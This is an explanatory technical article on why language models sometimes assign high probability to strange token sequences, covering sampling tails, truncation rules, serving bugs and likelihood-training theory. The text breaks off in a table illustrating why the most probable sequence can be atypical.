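# Why Language Models Give High Probability to Strange Token Sequences

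## What it means for a string of tokens to be probable

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Its developers train it on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next, and chatbots produce their answers by drawing from those predictions, one small piece at a time. Most of the output reads like something a person could have written, but a model may also repeat one syllable for a page, insert a word from an unrelated subject, switch to a private shorthand, or answer in the voice of a different character.

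Strange text is sometimes a malfunction, a departure from what the model predicted. In other cases, the model gave the strange continuation a high probability at the point where it appeared. Asking why it did so only makes sense if "probable" is used in one sense at a time.

### How a model scores text

A model reads and predicts text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, puts a typical vocabulary at ten thousand to a hundred thousand of them. The context of a token is everything that comes before it. The network works through the context layer by layer, and at every position and layer it holds a hidden state, a vector of numbers (roughly a thousand to ten thousand of them). For each token $v$ in the vocabulary it also stores an output vector $u_v$ of the same length. The dot product of the final hidden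 state $h$ with $u_v$ is that token's logit, a raw score that can be any real number:

$$z_v = h \cdot u_v$$

The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. It exponentiates every logit and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to one:

$$p(v \mid \text{context}) = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_w e^{z_w/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature, a setting that the developer or user picks at generation time. $T=1$ leaves the model's distribution unchanged. If a token is a million times less probable than the leading one at $T=1$, it is a thousand times less probable at $T=2$ and a trillion times less probable at $T=0.5$. The ranking of the tokens never changes. Because an exponential is never zero, every token keeps some probability in every context, even where it makes no sense. The many tokens that each have a tiny probability make up the tail.

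After drawing a token, the system appends it to the context and starts again. The probability of a string is therefore a product of conditional probabilities, by the chain rule:

$$p(x_1 \dots x_n) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(x_t \mid x_1 \dots x_{t-1})$$

Taking logarithms turns the product of the tokens' conditional probabilities into a sum. The surprisal of a token with probability $p$ is $-\ln p$, measured in nats, so a token with probability one half has a surprisal of 0.69 nats and a token with probability one in a million has a surprisal of 13.8 nats. Sampling each token in turn from its conditional distribution gives an exact sample from the distribution over whole strings. Always choosing the most likely next token may not produce the mode, which is the most probable complete string.

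The product gives the probability that a text *begins* with the string. To get the probability that the string is the complete text, *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (Cotterell, 2026) includes one more factor, the probability of an end-of-text marker after the last token. For example, "Once upon a" is a fairly probable way for a story to begin, but it is very unlikely to be the complete story because an end-of-text marker is very unlikely to follow "a".

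### Four quantities under one name

Softmax gives the probability of one token in its context, and that probability depends on the context. For example, "York" is almost certain after some passages that end in "New" and very unlikely after most other text.

The probability of a whole string depends mostly on its length. A hundred tokens with probability one half each give a string probability of about $8 \times 10^{-31}$, though the text can be ordinary. Any long text is very improbable as an exact sequence, so a tiny string probability is not evidence of strangeness. A fair comparison requires strings of similar length or an average per token.

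The probability of a class of strings, such as all gibberish or all responses that contain a threat, is the sum of the probabilities of its members, so a class can be nearly certain even when each member is nearly impossible. In Aboulalaâ's example, the tail holds 3% of the probability at each step. A 500-token response then contains at least one tail token with probability $1 - 0.97^{500}$, or about 0.9999998, even though each particular tail token was very unlikely.

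The sum is hard to compute for a rare class because nobody can list all its members. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) defines the target as the probability that a model's output has some property when the inputs come from a stated distribution. It explains that counting fails because, with $n$ samples, anything much rarer than $1/n$ nearly always gets a count of zero, so $10^{-10}$ and $10^{-20}$ look the same. In that paper's experiments, the model always outputs its top-scoring token, so only the input is random. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, study events with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$ and note that such events eventually become certain under heavy use. An event with a probability of one in a billion has a 63% chance of happening at least once in a billion independent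 tries.

One way around the counting problem is to sample from a distorted distribution that favours the rare property, then weight each sample by the ratio of its true probability to its distorted one. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) used this method to estimate how often a small model trained on children's stories would continue a story about a rhinoceros with 100 tokens that were very hard to read. Plain sampling left many of the extreme categories empty, even with 4.2 million continuations. Distorted sampling, using a similar number of tokens, could estimate densities orders of magnitude lower, though the paper's error analysis suggests that the most extreme estimates are accurate only to an order of magnitude.

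Finally, a string has a probability without context, when only a start-of-text marker comes before it. People may mean this probability when they say that a model "would never write that", but users of chat products hardly ever create this condition. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, came close to it with sixteen open models by supplying short neutral openers such as "Actually," and leaving out the chat template, the role markers that chat systems put around each message. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote about programming 27.1% of the time and mathematics 24.6%, while Meta's Llama models leaned towards literature. The template is also context and changes the probabilities a lot. With it back in place, models often just asked what the user wanted.

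Models also stay closer to their training data when the context is nearly empty. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) compared text that two families of small models produced from nothing, or from a bare instruction to write, with their continuations of 1,000-token documents. The unprompted text was closer to the training data, especially in short outputs. A string's probability without context therefore partly reflects what the model absorbed in training, but it is a weak guide to what the model will do in the middle of a long conversation. In the extreme case, a random password has negligible probability without context, but each character may be nearly certain once the model has been given the password and asked to copy it.

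### One improbable token, then a hundred near-certain ones

Suppose a model generates a token that had a probability of one in a million, and each of the next hundred tokens has probability 0.99. Those hundred tokens together have probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 0.37. The whole string has probability $3.7 \times 10^{-7}$, or 14.8 nats, of which the first token contributes 13.8.

An ordinary passage of the same length in which every token has probability one half has a negative log probability of 70 nats. The strange string is about $10^{24}$ times more probable. This is plausible because the passage is only one of an enormous number of ordinary passages.

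To explain why a model wrote a page of nonsense, we have to explain both why the nonsense started and why it continued. It may have started because sampling happened to pick an improbable token. If the chance of that is one in a million at each step, a million responses of 500 tokens would contain about 500 such starts. But chance can't explain the next hundred tokens, because the model gave each of them a probability close to 1 given the preceding text.

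Long runs of near-certain tokens are common in normal output. Entropy measures the model's uncertainty about the next token. It is the average surprisal of that token under the model's own distribution, and it is near zero when one token has almost all the probability. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) examined a million tokens of model-written reasoning and found that 80% had an entropy below 0.672. The few high-entropy tokens appeared where the text could go several ways, while the low-entropy ones were often word endings or pieces of code and formulas. Entropy was even more concentrated in hardware-design code, where *EARL* (2025) found that over 80% of some 210,000 generated tokens had an entropy below 0.15. Neither paper is about strange text, but both show that a model's uncertainty is concentrated at a few positions, where one unlucky choice can commit it to a long stretch of high-probability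 tokens.

### Rare, unexpected, odd

"Unusual" is as ambiguous as "probable". A string can be rare in the training data, which we can check by counting. It can be unexpected in context, meaning that the model gave it a low probability at that point. Or it can seem odd to a human reader. People confuse these meanings because they mostly coincide in everyday text.

The probability a model assigns to text can differ greatly from how common that text is. Among the hard-to-read continuations, Dorman and colleagues found a rhinoceros story in which the animal has a friend named "Trurururu", whose name then grows until the syllable "ru" fills the rest of the text. The model gave this continuation a high probability, although nothing like it occurs in the training stories and no human author would write it. Conversely, "the" is a very common token, but the model gives it a very low probability straight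 after another "the".

*What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) treats a string's probability as depending on both how likely anyone is to express its message and whether its wording is grammatical. For example, the older model GPT-2 gives "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people on Earth rarely mention several moons. When two sentences said nearly the same thing, the models gave the grammatical one a higher probability about 80% of the time. But across large pools of unmatched English sentences, none of the paper's scores based on token probabilities separated grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones well. The chance that a random grammatical sentence outscored a random ungrammatical one never exceeded 0.75, where guessing would give 0.5. So a low score may reflect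 an unlikely message rather than bad grammar.

A model can apparently give a string high probability even when its hidden states contain information that the string is ungrammatical. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes, small classifiers trained on hidden states, predict grammaticality better than string probability does, and that their outputs correlate only moderately with string probability.

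A better model of text is also not automatically a better model of readers. Cotterell reviews studies in which surprisal predicted human reading times better as models grew, up to a point, and then worse as they fitted their training text more closely. Some researchers attribute the decline to looking only at the final layer. Reading time measures effort, which isn't quite the same as a sense of oddness, but the finding is reason enough not to substitute a model's surprisal for a reader's.

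### Thirteen point eight nats

Log-odds measure how far a strange token's probability must rise for the token to become likely. The log-odds of a token with probability $p$ are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. They are −13.8 at one in a million, a round number for a word that doesn't fit the sentence, and zero at one half. Raising a token from one in a million to an even chance therefore takes about 13.8 nats, and reaching 99% takes another 4.6. A token that starts at one in a thousand needs only 6.9 nats to reach an even chance. Any explanation of a strange output that the model rated as probable has to identify the source of this increase in log-odds.

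At temperature 1 the log-odds of a token $v$ are

$$\ln\frac{p_v}{1-p_v} = z_v - \ln\sum_{w \neq v} e^{z_w}$$

so the nats can arrive by raising the token's own logit or by lowering its competitors. Logits are dot products, which leaves two places to look: the final hidden state and the output vectors. Temperature alone won't do it. It preserves the ranking, and a token that ranks below some other token can never reach one half. A lucky draw supplies no nats at all, because a token that comes up at one in a million had a probability of one in a million.

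Context is the obvious supplier. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, work with the log-odds of a concept $c$ against its alternative $c'$, given a context $x$:

$$\ln\frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = \ln\frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \ln\frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid c')}$$

The first term on the right is the prior and the second is the evidence. The concept might be a persona, the character or kind of speaker whose text the model is producing. If each token of context is twice as probable under $c$ as under $c'$, whatever came before it, then twenty tokens supply 13.9 nats, enough to bring a one-in-a-million persona to even odds. Twenty is an optimistic count, because Bigelow and colleagues fitted a curve on which evidence grows more slowly than the number of examples. With that adjustment, their formula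 closely tracked the probabilities of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on settings held out from the fit (a correlation of 0.98 across five personas). Evidence for a persona also makes a strange word more probable only to the extent that the persona would use that word.

Without access to a model's weights, researchers often can't measure the lift. At the time of *Certain but not Probable?* (2025), OpenAI and DeepSeek showed users the probabilities of only the top 20 tokens at each step. A word with a probability of one in a million falls far outside that list, so users can't see the probability it starts from. Researchers who have the weights can compute the full distribution and try to trace how the lift develops through the layers. Later cases use four terms from that work. A latent direction is a direction in the space of hidden states that corresponds to some property of the text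 or the speaker. Steering means adding such a direction to the hidden states during generation to see how the output changes. The logit lens applies the output layer to a hidden state from a middle layer to see which token the model would predict if it stopped there. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite hidden states as a sum of a few features, which researchers then try to interpret.

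## Strange outputs the model never rated as probable

Some strange tokens appear without gaining those 13.8 nats. The random draw may pick a token to which the model gave a tiny probability. Or an error in the software that runs the model may cause the token to be drawn from a distribution that the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) would not produce. Neither case requires a theory about personas or training data, so these are the explanations to rule out first.

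### Draws from the tail

A very thin tail still matters in a long response. Suppose the tail holds a total of 0.0001 at each step, 300 times less than in Aboulalaâ's example. A reasoning model may write 20,000 tokens on one hard problem, and the probability that at least one of them comes from the tail is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{20000} \approx 1 - e^{-2} \approx 0.86$$

A response of that length would contain two tail tokens on average. With a vocabulary of 262,272 tokens, a typical tail token would have a probability of around $4 \times 10^{-10}$ at any one step. In practice, the tail's total probability changes from step to step, but the expected number of tail tokens is still the sum of that probability over all the steps.

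ZAYA1-8B, a small reasoning model from Zyphra, has a vocabulary of exactly that size. In *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report*, Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues (2026) describe random tokens interrupting its chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer. In one example, an Ethiopic letter appeared mid-sentence while the model was working through the brackets in a logical expression, and the model then continued with the brackets as before. In other examples, the stray token was a Chinese character or a placeholder that the tokenizer reserves but never uses.

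To find these cases, Washbourne and colleagues borrowed a rule from *CWM* (2025), Meta's report on a coding model. The rule flags a token that is both rare and improbable. Rarity comes from the token's ID number, because the tokenizer builds common tokens first and gives them low numbers. Meta set the cutoff at 100,000. For improbability, the token's log-probability must be at least 2 nats below what it would have if all $N$ tokens in the vocabulary were equally likely:

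$$\ln p < -\ln N - 2$$

This means a probability below about one in a million for Meta's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, and below about one in two million for ZAYA1-8B's larger vocabulary.

Washbourne and colleagues recorded the three most probable tokens at each step and stopped a response as soon as the rule flagged something. Entropy rose sharply around the flagged token, but the top three tokens together still held a median of 70% of the probability, and the most probable one was a sensible continuation, most often "the". They conclude that sampling had picked one of a great many very improbable tokens. That seems right, although such tokens can't have accounted for all of the other 30%, because $N$ tokens that each have a probability below $e^{-2}/N$ can hold at most $e^{-2}$, or 13.5%, in total.

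In the worst checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from partway through training), the rule flagged 19.9% of responses. If those responses had 17,600 tokens each, the median length in an early stage of the model's reinforcement learning, a tail that produced one flagged token in every 80,000 would be enough to reach that rate. Chance may not be the only cause by that stage, because reinforcement learning can make such tokens more common when it rewards correct answers that happen to contain them.

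### Cutting off the tail

Most systems don't sample from the full distribution. They first discard some of the tokens and rescale the rest so that their probabilities add up to one. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) defines the common rules for this:

| Rule | Tokens it keeps |
|---|---|
| Top-k | The $k$ most probable tokens |
| Top-p | The smallest set of leading tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$ |
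| Epsilon | Every token with a probability above a fixed $\varepsilon$ |
| Min-p | Every token at least $p_{\min}$ times as probable as the leading one |

Top-k keeps the same number of tokens however certain the model is. With $k = 50$, it keeps 49 alternatives to "York" even when "York" has nearly all the probability. Top-p adapts better to the model's certainty, and a setting of 0.999 removes a tail with a total probability of 0.0001. It works less well when the model is very uncertain. If junk tokens hold 10% of the probability at some step, a top-p of 0.95 still keeps half of that 10%.

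Min-p removes tokens whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's probability. When Washbourne and colleagues applied it to their worst checkpoint with a threshold of $10^{-5}$, the share of flagged responses fell from 19.9% to 0.1%. Such a drop follows almost directly from the definitions, because the flag requires a probability below one in two million, and this setting removes every such token wherever the most likely token has a probability above about 5%. The experiment does show that a very light cut is enough. It provides no evidence about strange words that the model gave an ordinary probability, because those would survive the cut.

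A higher temperature weakens the protection. If the system applies temperature before min-p, a token survives when its logit satisfies

$$z_v \geq z_{\max} - T \ln\frac{1}{p_{\min}}$$

With $p_{\min} = 10^{-5}$, min-p keeps tokens up to 11.5 nats below the most likely token at temperature 1 and up to 23 nats below it at temperature 2. *Min-k Sampling* (2026) criticises both top-p and min-p for admitting more noise as the temperature rises.

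Heavier cuts can also remove improbable tokens that are useful. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) gives the example of "Wait", which can send a line of reasoning in a new direction. Researchers also disagree about whether min-p improves text in general. *Turning Up the Heat* (2024), which introduced the method, claimed gains in creativity and coherence. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) reanalysed that paper's human ratings and found a significant advantage in only one of twelve comparisons after correcting for the number of tests.

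### When the server draws from the wrong distribution

To produce text from a model's weights, software has to split the calculation across chips, round the numbers, sort the tokens and sample one. A bug in any of these steps can change the output even though the weights stay the same.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three such bugs that affected the company's Claude models in August and September 2025. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. The other two affected how the servers chose tokens.

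On 25 August, Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to its servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. A speed optimisation then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear in that context. An answer to an English question might contain a Thai greeting in the middle, and code might contain obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August, and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change. The server had computed a high probability for the Thai word, so anyone who looked only at the server's figures would have concluded that the model rated the word as probable.

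The other fault's history goes back to December 2024, when Anthropic noticed that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, and added a workaround. Claude normally samples with top-p at 0.99 or 0.999, which requires sorting tokens by probability across many chips. The model computed these probabilities in a 16-bit number format, but the compiler, which translates the code into instructions for the chip, converted some operations to 32 bits to make them faster. As a result, operations that should have agreed on the most probable token sometimes disagreed, and that token could disappear from the candidates.

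In late August 2025, Anthropic deployed new sampling code to fix the mismatch and removed the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary. But the workaround had been hiding another bug. To save time, the software used an approximate version of top-k that was supposed to make mistakes only among the least probable tokens. For certain batch sizes (the number of requests that a chip handles together) and certain model configurations, it returned completely wrong results. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and switching on a debugging tool could change the outcome. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and received reports about Opus 3 that were consistent with it. Its engineers couldn't reproduce the fault in Sonnet 4, but they reversed the change there too. They then switched to exact top-k.

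Removing the most probable token inflates the other tokens' probabilities most when the model is most certain. If the removed token had probability $p_{\max}$ and all the others remain candidates, rescaling multiplies each of their probabilities by $1/(1-p_{\max})$. They become 2.5 times as probable when $p_{\max}$ is 0.6, and a thousand times as probable when it is 0.999. The latter is a gain of 6.9 nats that comes from the rescaling, not the model's weights.

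Anthropic's usual evaluations missed these problems, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Anthropic's experience suggests that a faulty server can produce a brief slip followed by normal text, which complicates Washbourne and colleagues' use of recovery as a sign of sampled gibberish. They argue that numerical faults and corrupted memory generally persist through the response.

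ChatGPT's failure in February 2024 was much more noticeable. Gizmodo reported that users were posting screenshots of long nonsensical answers. OpenAI opened an investigation on the evening of 20 February and identified the problem within seven minutes. According to OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024), an optimisation had introduced a bug into the step where the model picks the numbers that stand for tokens. The model picked slightly wrong numbers, which produced nonsensical sequences of words. The underlying cause was that inference kernels, small programs that carry out the model's calculations on graphics chips, gave incorrect results in certain hardware configurations. It is unclear from OpenAI's short account whether the errors affected the logits or only the final draw. In either case, the nonsense came from the hardware and software, not from the model's training.

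### Recomputing the probability

To check for either cause, one can append the strange output to the exact context, including any hidden instructions and the chat template, and run the whole text through a trusted implementation of the same weights. A single pass gives the logits at every position, which determine the log-probability of each token that appeared. If the strange token has a high probability, the model did favour it in that context, and something must have raised its log-probability. If the probability is very low, the likely explanations are a tail draw and a serving fault.

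The check scores the original text because generating a new response would prove little. Computers round after every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order depends on the hardware and on what else the server is processing. As *IMMACULATE* (2026) explains, a tiny numerical error can change one token, and the rest of the response may then be completely different. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a large Qwen model answered the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different outputs, even though it always chose the most probable token.

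These rounding errors are small. When Washbourne and colleagues compared the log-probabilities from their sampling and training software, the average difference, measured as a KL divergence, was 0.00013, although they had to match the precision of several operations to get it that low. Individual tokens can differ by more, but ordinary noise of this size won't turn a one-in-a-million token into a likely one.

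Looking at tokens one at a time is important because an average can hide a single improbable token. A token with a surprisal of 13.8 nats adds only 0.014 nats to the average over a 1,000-token response. In a long stretch of nonsense, the first few odd tokens are the most informative, since the rest may just be likely continuations of them.

A token's low probability doesn't show whether it came from bad luck or a bug. One way to tell is to count tail tokens over many responses. They should appear about as often as the trusted distribution predicts, so a server that inserts Thai greetings far more often than that has a fault.

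If the server's random seed is available, there is a more direct test. Many systems sample by adding random noise to each logit and choosing the token with the highest total:

$$\hat{t} = \arg\max_i \,(z_i + T g_i)$$

Here $g_i$ is the noise for token $i$, which is fully determined by the seed. An improbable token is sampled when its noise is large enough. Repeating the calculation on a trusted implementation with the same seed and context should therefore give the same strange token if it was a fair draw, and usually a different one if the server was at fault. Karvonen and colleagues use the gap between the totals for the original and recomputed tokens as a score. In their experiments with correctly running servers, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly.

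They also tried the method on a simulated bug in which the sampler ignored the logits 1% of the time and chose a token at random, from the top 2 in one version and the top 32 in the other. For an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the averaged score detected both versions without needing many tokens. For a larger Qwen model, it couldn't distinguish the top-2 version from normal differences between types of hardware. Scores that gave more weight to rare, large gaps worked much better. They may also help detect strange text, because a tail token inserted by a buggy server should produce a very large gap.

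The main obstacle to this check is access. Only Anthropic and OpenAI can run it on their closed models, so outsiders must rely on accounts like the two above. When a company releases a model's weights, anyone with enough hardware can run the check, but results can vary a lot between hosts. Karvonen and colleagues cite an evaluation by Moonshot AI, the developer of the open model Kimi K2, in which the model's tool use on some hosts was only 61–72% similar to that of a reference version. Differences between hosts also matter in the dispute over whether the illegible reasoning of another open model, DeepSeek-R1, comes from the model itself.

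## What likelihood training does with rare strings and unfamiliar contexts

When a model really did give a strange token high probability, the cause lies in its weights and the context. Most of what the weights encode comes from pretraining, in which an algorithm adjusts them to lower the surprisal of each next token in the training text. This raises the text's probability, or likelihood, so researchers call it likelihood training. The training constrains some predictions tightly and others hardly at all.

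### What the loss penalises

Let $q(v \mid c)$ be the probability that token $v$ follows context $c$ in real text, and $p(v \mid c)$ the model's estimate. The average surprisal in that context is the cross-entropy, which splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_v q(v \mid c)\ln p(v \mid c) = -\sum_v q(v \mid c)\ln q(v \mid c) + \sum_v q(v \mid c)\ln\frac{q(v \mid c)}{p(v \mid c)}$$

The first part of the loss is the entropy of real text, which training cannot reduce. The second part, which training can lower, is the KL divergence between the distribution of real text and the model's distribution. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise.

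Each term in the KL divergence is multiplied by $q$, so a token that never follows the context ($q = 0$) drops out of the sum, whatever probability the model gives it. Such tokens raise the loss only indirectly, by taking probability from tokens that do occur. If the model gives them a total probability of $\varepsilon$ and is otherwise right, the loss rises by $-\ln(1-\varepsilon)$, which is about $\varepsilon$ for small $\varepsilon$.

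If a token follows a context 1% of the time but the model gives it a probability of one in a million, the average loss rises by 0.082 nats. If the model instead gives 1% to a token that never occurs there, the average loss rises by 0.010 nats, about one-eighth as much. Giving zero probability to a token that does occur would make the loss infinite. When the right probabilities are uncertain, a model therefore does better to spread its probability too widely than too narrowly.

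If a model gives stray tokens a total probability of 0.0001 at each step, a 20,000-token response would contain about two of them, and the training loss would rise by 0.0001 nats per token. The loss doesn't depend on how the model divides the probability among the stray tokens. One absurd word with a probability of 1% raises the loss as much as 100,000 absurd words that share the 1%, even though the single word's log probability is 9.2 nats above that of a one-in-a-million word.

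The training signal also weakens as a token becomes less probable. When the text continues with some other token, the gradient of the loss with respect to the logit $z_v$ is the token's probability $p_v$. The downward push on a one-in-a-million token is therefore about a million times weaker than the push on a token to which the model wrongly assigns a probability near 1.

This is one reason to cut off the tail when sampling. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) proved in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has a nonzero probability in real text. That probability may still be far lower than the one the model assigns.

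### How well models estimate rare strings

Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so researchers test models on artificial languages whose probabilities they can calculate. In *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) trained a medium-sized GPT-2 network on 1.5 million English sentences and used the sentences it generated as the artificial language. They then trained new models on a million of the generated sentences and compared the new models' probabilities with the true ones on 500,000 fresh sentences.

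The new models underestimated the probability of most of the fresh sentences. Some underestimation is unavoidable because the average of $\ln q - \ln p$ over sentences drawn from $q$ is the KL divergence, which is never negative, so any imperfect model must underestimate on average. The more informative findings are that the error grew for rarer sentences, and that it shrank with training but levelled off at 30 million sentences. By contrast, a model trained repeatedly on the same sentences learned their probabilities almost exactly after about five passes, even for the rare ones.

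To find out where the missing probability had gone, LeBrun and colleagues applied up to 30 random edits to each test sentence, swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens. The model's probability estimates were about right after a few edits but too high after more, and they were also too high for strings of random tokens. So the model had given gibberish some of the probability that belonged to rare but well-formed sentences.

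An overestimated probability can still be tiny. If a string's true probability is $10^{-100}$, a model can overestimate it by a factor of a billion and still never produce the string in practice. The finding explains why the tail contains junk, but not why a model would give a long strange passage a probability near 1. LeBrun and colleagues acknowledge that their language, generated by the same kind of network as the models trained on it, is probably less structured than English.

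A second artificial language shows how estimates for particular strings go wrong. In *Are Language Models Any Good at Density Modeling?*, Ranga, Bedampeta and colleagues (2026) wrote out the numbers from zero to two million in words and trained a small model on a tenth of them, sampled from a distribution they chose. The model soon wrote malformed numbers less than 1% of the time. When the numbers were equally likely, the KL divergence fell from 0.228 early in training to 0.004 at the end. The model also learned a distribution that rose and fell in a wave every ten numbers, because the last word of a number shows where it falls in that cycle.

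The model failed when the wave repeated every three numbers. No single word shows a number's remainder after division by three, so the model had no usable pattern for telling the rare strings from the common ones. It gave all the numbers roughly the same probability, and the divergence rose slightly, from 0.69 to 0.73. Under the true distribution, a number that leaves a remainder of two is only about 0.13 times as likely as the average number, so a flat estimate makes it more than seven times too probable.

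Ranga and colleagues also found that the model gave too much probability to short numbers that often appear inside longer ones, especially "one". This is partly because wasted probability adds so little to the loss. In the language, 1,101,101 numbers begin with "one", and only the number "one" itself ends there, so the model should give an ending after an initial "one" a probability of about one in 1.1 million. But numbers often end after a later "one", as in "twenty one". If this pattern carries over and the model gives the ending after an initial "one" a probability of one in 100,000, the complete string "one" becomes eleven times too probable, while the loss in that context rises by less than 0.00001 nats.

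Errors also depend on how many continuations a context allows. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, analyse a context with $k$ equally likely next tokens out of a vocabulary of $d$. In their simplified model, after a long training time $t$,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \frac{k(d-k)}{td}$$

When $k$ is much smaller than $d$, this is close to $k/t$. The divergence comes entirely from probability the model gives to tokens that never follow the context, and the model gives those tokens about a hundred times as much probability when the context has a hundred possible continuations as when it has one. Each of the hundred appears only a hundredth of the time, so the model gets a weaker signal about each one.

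The size of a model's hidden state also limits the distributions the model can express. To represent every possible choice of $k$ equally likely tokens, the hidden state needs at least about $2k$ dimensions, even under ideal conditions. This is a form of the softmax bottleneck, which arises when the hidden state has far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has tokens.

Zucchet and colleagues tested the theory on text generated from the three-word statistics of children's stories, in which only the last two words affect the next one. Among contexts that occurred equally often, their small model did worse on the more ambiguous ones, and it consistently erred by giving probability to words that never followed them. They found the same trend in OLMo-2, a family of open models, by treating the 13-billion-parameter version's predictions as correct and scoring the one-billion-parameter version against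 them. This is weaker evidence than the artificial test because the larger model is an imperfect estimate of real text.

LeBrun and colleagues had found a seemingly opposite pattern, in which models learned lower-entropy artificial languages less accurately. But they compared whole languages, using sentences with the same true probability, whereas Zucchet and colleagues compared contexts within one language. A sentence with a probability of $10^{-30}$ may be ordinary in a high-entropy language but very unusual in a low-entropy one. This could explain part of the difference between the two results.

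Comparing contexts matters more for strange text, because models generate text one token at a time. A junk token is most likely to appear where many different continuations are plausible.

### Contexts unlike anything in training

The loss for a body of text is an average over contexts. If context $c$ occurs with frequency $q(c)$, its KL divergence $D_c$ contributes $q(c)\,D_c$. If a kind of context makes up one position in a trillion and the model's KL divergence there is 13.8 nats, the average loss rises by about $1.4 \times 10^{-11}$ nats. A context that never occurs contributes nothing, so the model could predict anything there without affecting the training loss.

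Models usually handle new contexts well, so novelty alone isn't the problem. Nearly every context longer than a few tokens is new or almost new, but most resemble old ones, and because the same weights serve all contexts, patterns learned from one carry over to others. Zucchet and colleagues found rare contexts in which the two OLMo models agreed closely. When they inspected these contexts, they found that the models were copying from earlier in the text, which works even for sequences absent from the training data.

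The training data may contain no good precedent for what follows a stray token or a corrupted passage. Human writers rarely drop a letter from another script into a logical expression and carry on, so training gives little direct guidance on what should come next. ZAYA1-8B recovered from its stray Ethiopic letter, while Dorman and colleagues' story model repeated "ru" to the end. The loss is compatible with both recovery and repetition, and which one happens depends on what the network learned from other contexts.

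Vaishnavh Nagarajan, in *What does a language model model?*, offers an argument about what the logits do in such cases. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so the loss fixes the differences between logits and leaves their overall level free. He was trying to explain why a proposed hallucination detector might work. The detector takes the logit of a generated token and compares it with the following quantity at the next step:

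$$\ln \sum_w e^{z_w}$$

The detector flags the token if this total is much lower than the earlier logit. It isn't obvious why this should help, because the second quantity comes from predicting a different token.

Nagarajan suspects that gradient descent creates the connection. In familiar contexts, training pushes some logits far up and the rest far down, so the total grows. In bizarre contexts, training leaves the logits unconstrained, and they may stay small. A low total would then indicate an unlikely context, even though developers never trained the model to judge contexts.

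In a simple case, where each context has its own logits, all starting at zero, and training adjusts them directly, a low log-sum-exp of the logits does identify a context that training never reached. Every update adds up to zero across the vocabulary, so the average logit stays at zero. With 100,000 tokens, the log-sum-exp in an untouched context is $\ln 100{,}000$, or 11.5. Where training has reduced the combined probability of impossible tokens to 1%, it is about 16, whether the context allows one continuation or a thousand.

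Real networks use the same weights to produce logits in every context, so training on ordinary text keeps changing the logits in bizarre contexts too. If those logits stayed near their small starting values, the model would give each of the 100,000 tokens a probability of about one in 100,000, and its output after an odd token would turn into a random mixture of words. In the "ru" story, the model instead became confident in a context with no parallel in its training data. Nagarajan's argument may describe a tendency, and he leaves open whether anyone can state it mathematically. It doesn't guarantee that a model will be uncertain in strange contexts.

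An odd prompt can make a model favour a token it had almost ruled out. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) took passages from Wikipedia and searched for a short string of tokens to put before each one that would make a chosen token the model's most likely next token. They tested Llama-7b and two Falcon models, using gradients to decide which prompt tokens to swap. With prompts of ten tokens or fewer, they could make the passage's real next token the top prediction at least 97% of the time. They could do the same at least 85% of the time for the 75 tokens the model had originally ranked highest.

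They also tried tokens that were among the model's least likely, and prompts of four tokens or fewer made some of them the most likely next token. For four prompt tokens to raise a token's probability from one in a million to one half, each must add about 3.5 nats on average, five times what each token of context added in the earlier persona example.

That comparison is rough, because a top-ranked token can have a probability well below one half. The definition also allows the prompt to contain the target token, so copying could explain some of the successes. An algorithm searched for these prompts, so the experiment shows that they exist but not how often a user would type one by accident. Still, it shows that a token with a very low probability in one context can become likely in a slightly different one.

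### When the most probable string is a bad one

Even when a model's probabilities are accurate, its most probable sequence can be strange. If a coin that lands on heads 75% of the time is tossed 16 times, the most probable sequence is all heads, although most people would expect about 12 heads and four tails.

| Heads | Probability of one such sequence | Number of sequences | Probability of that many heads |
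|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.0100 | 1 | 1.0% |
| 14 | 0.00111 | 120 | 13.4% |
| 12 | 0.000124 | 1,820 | 22.5% |
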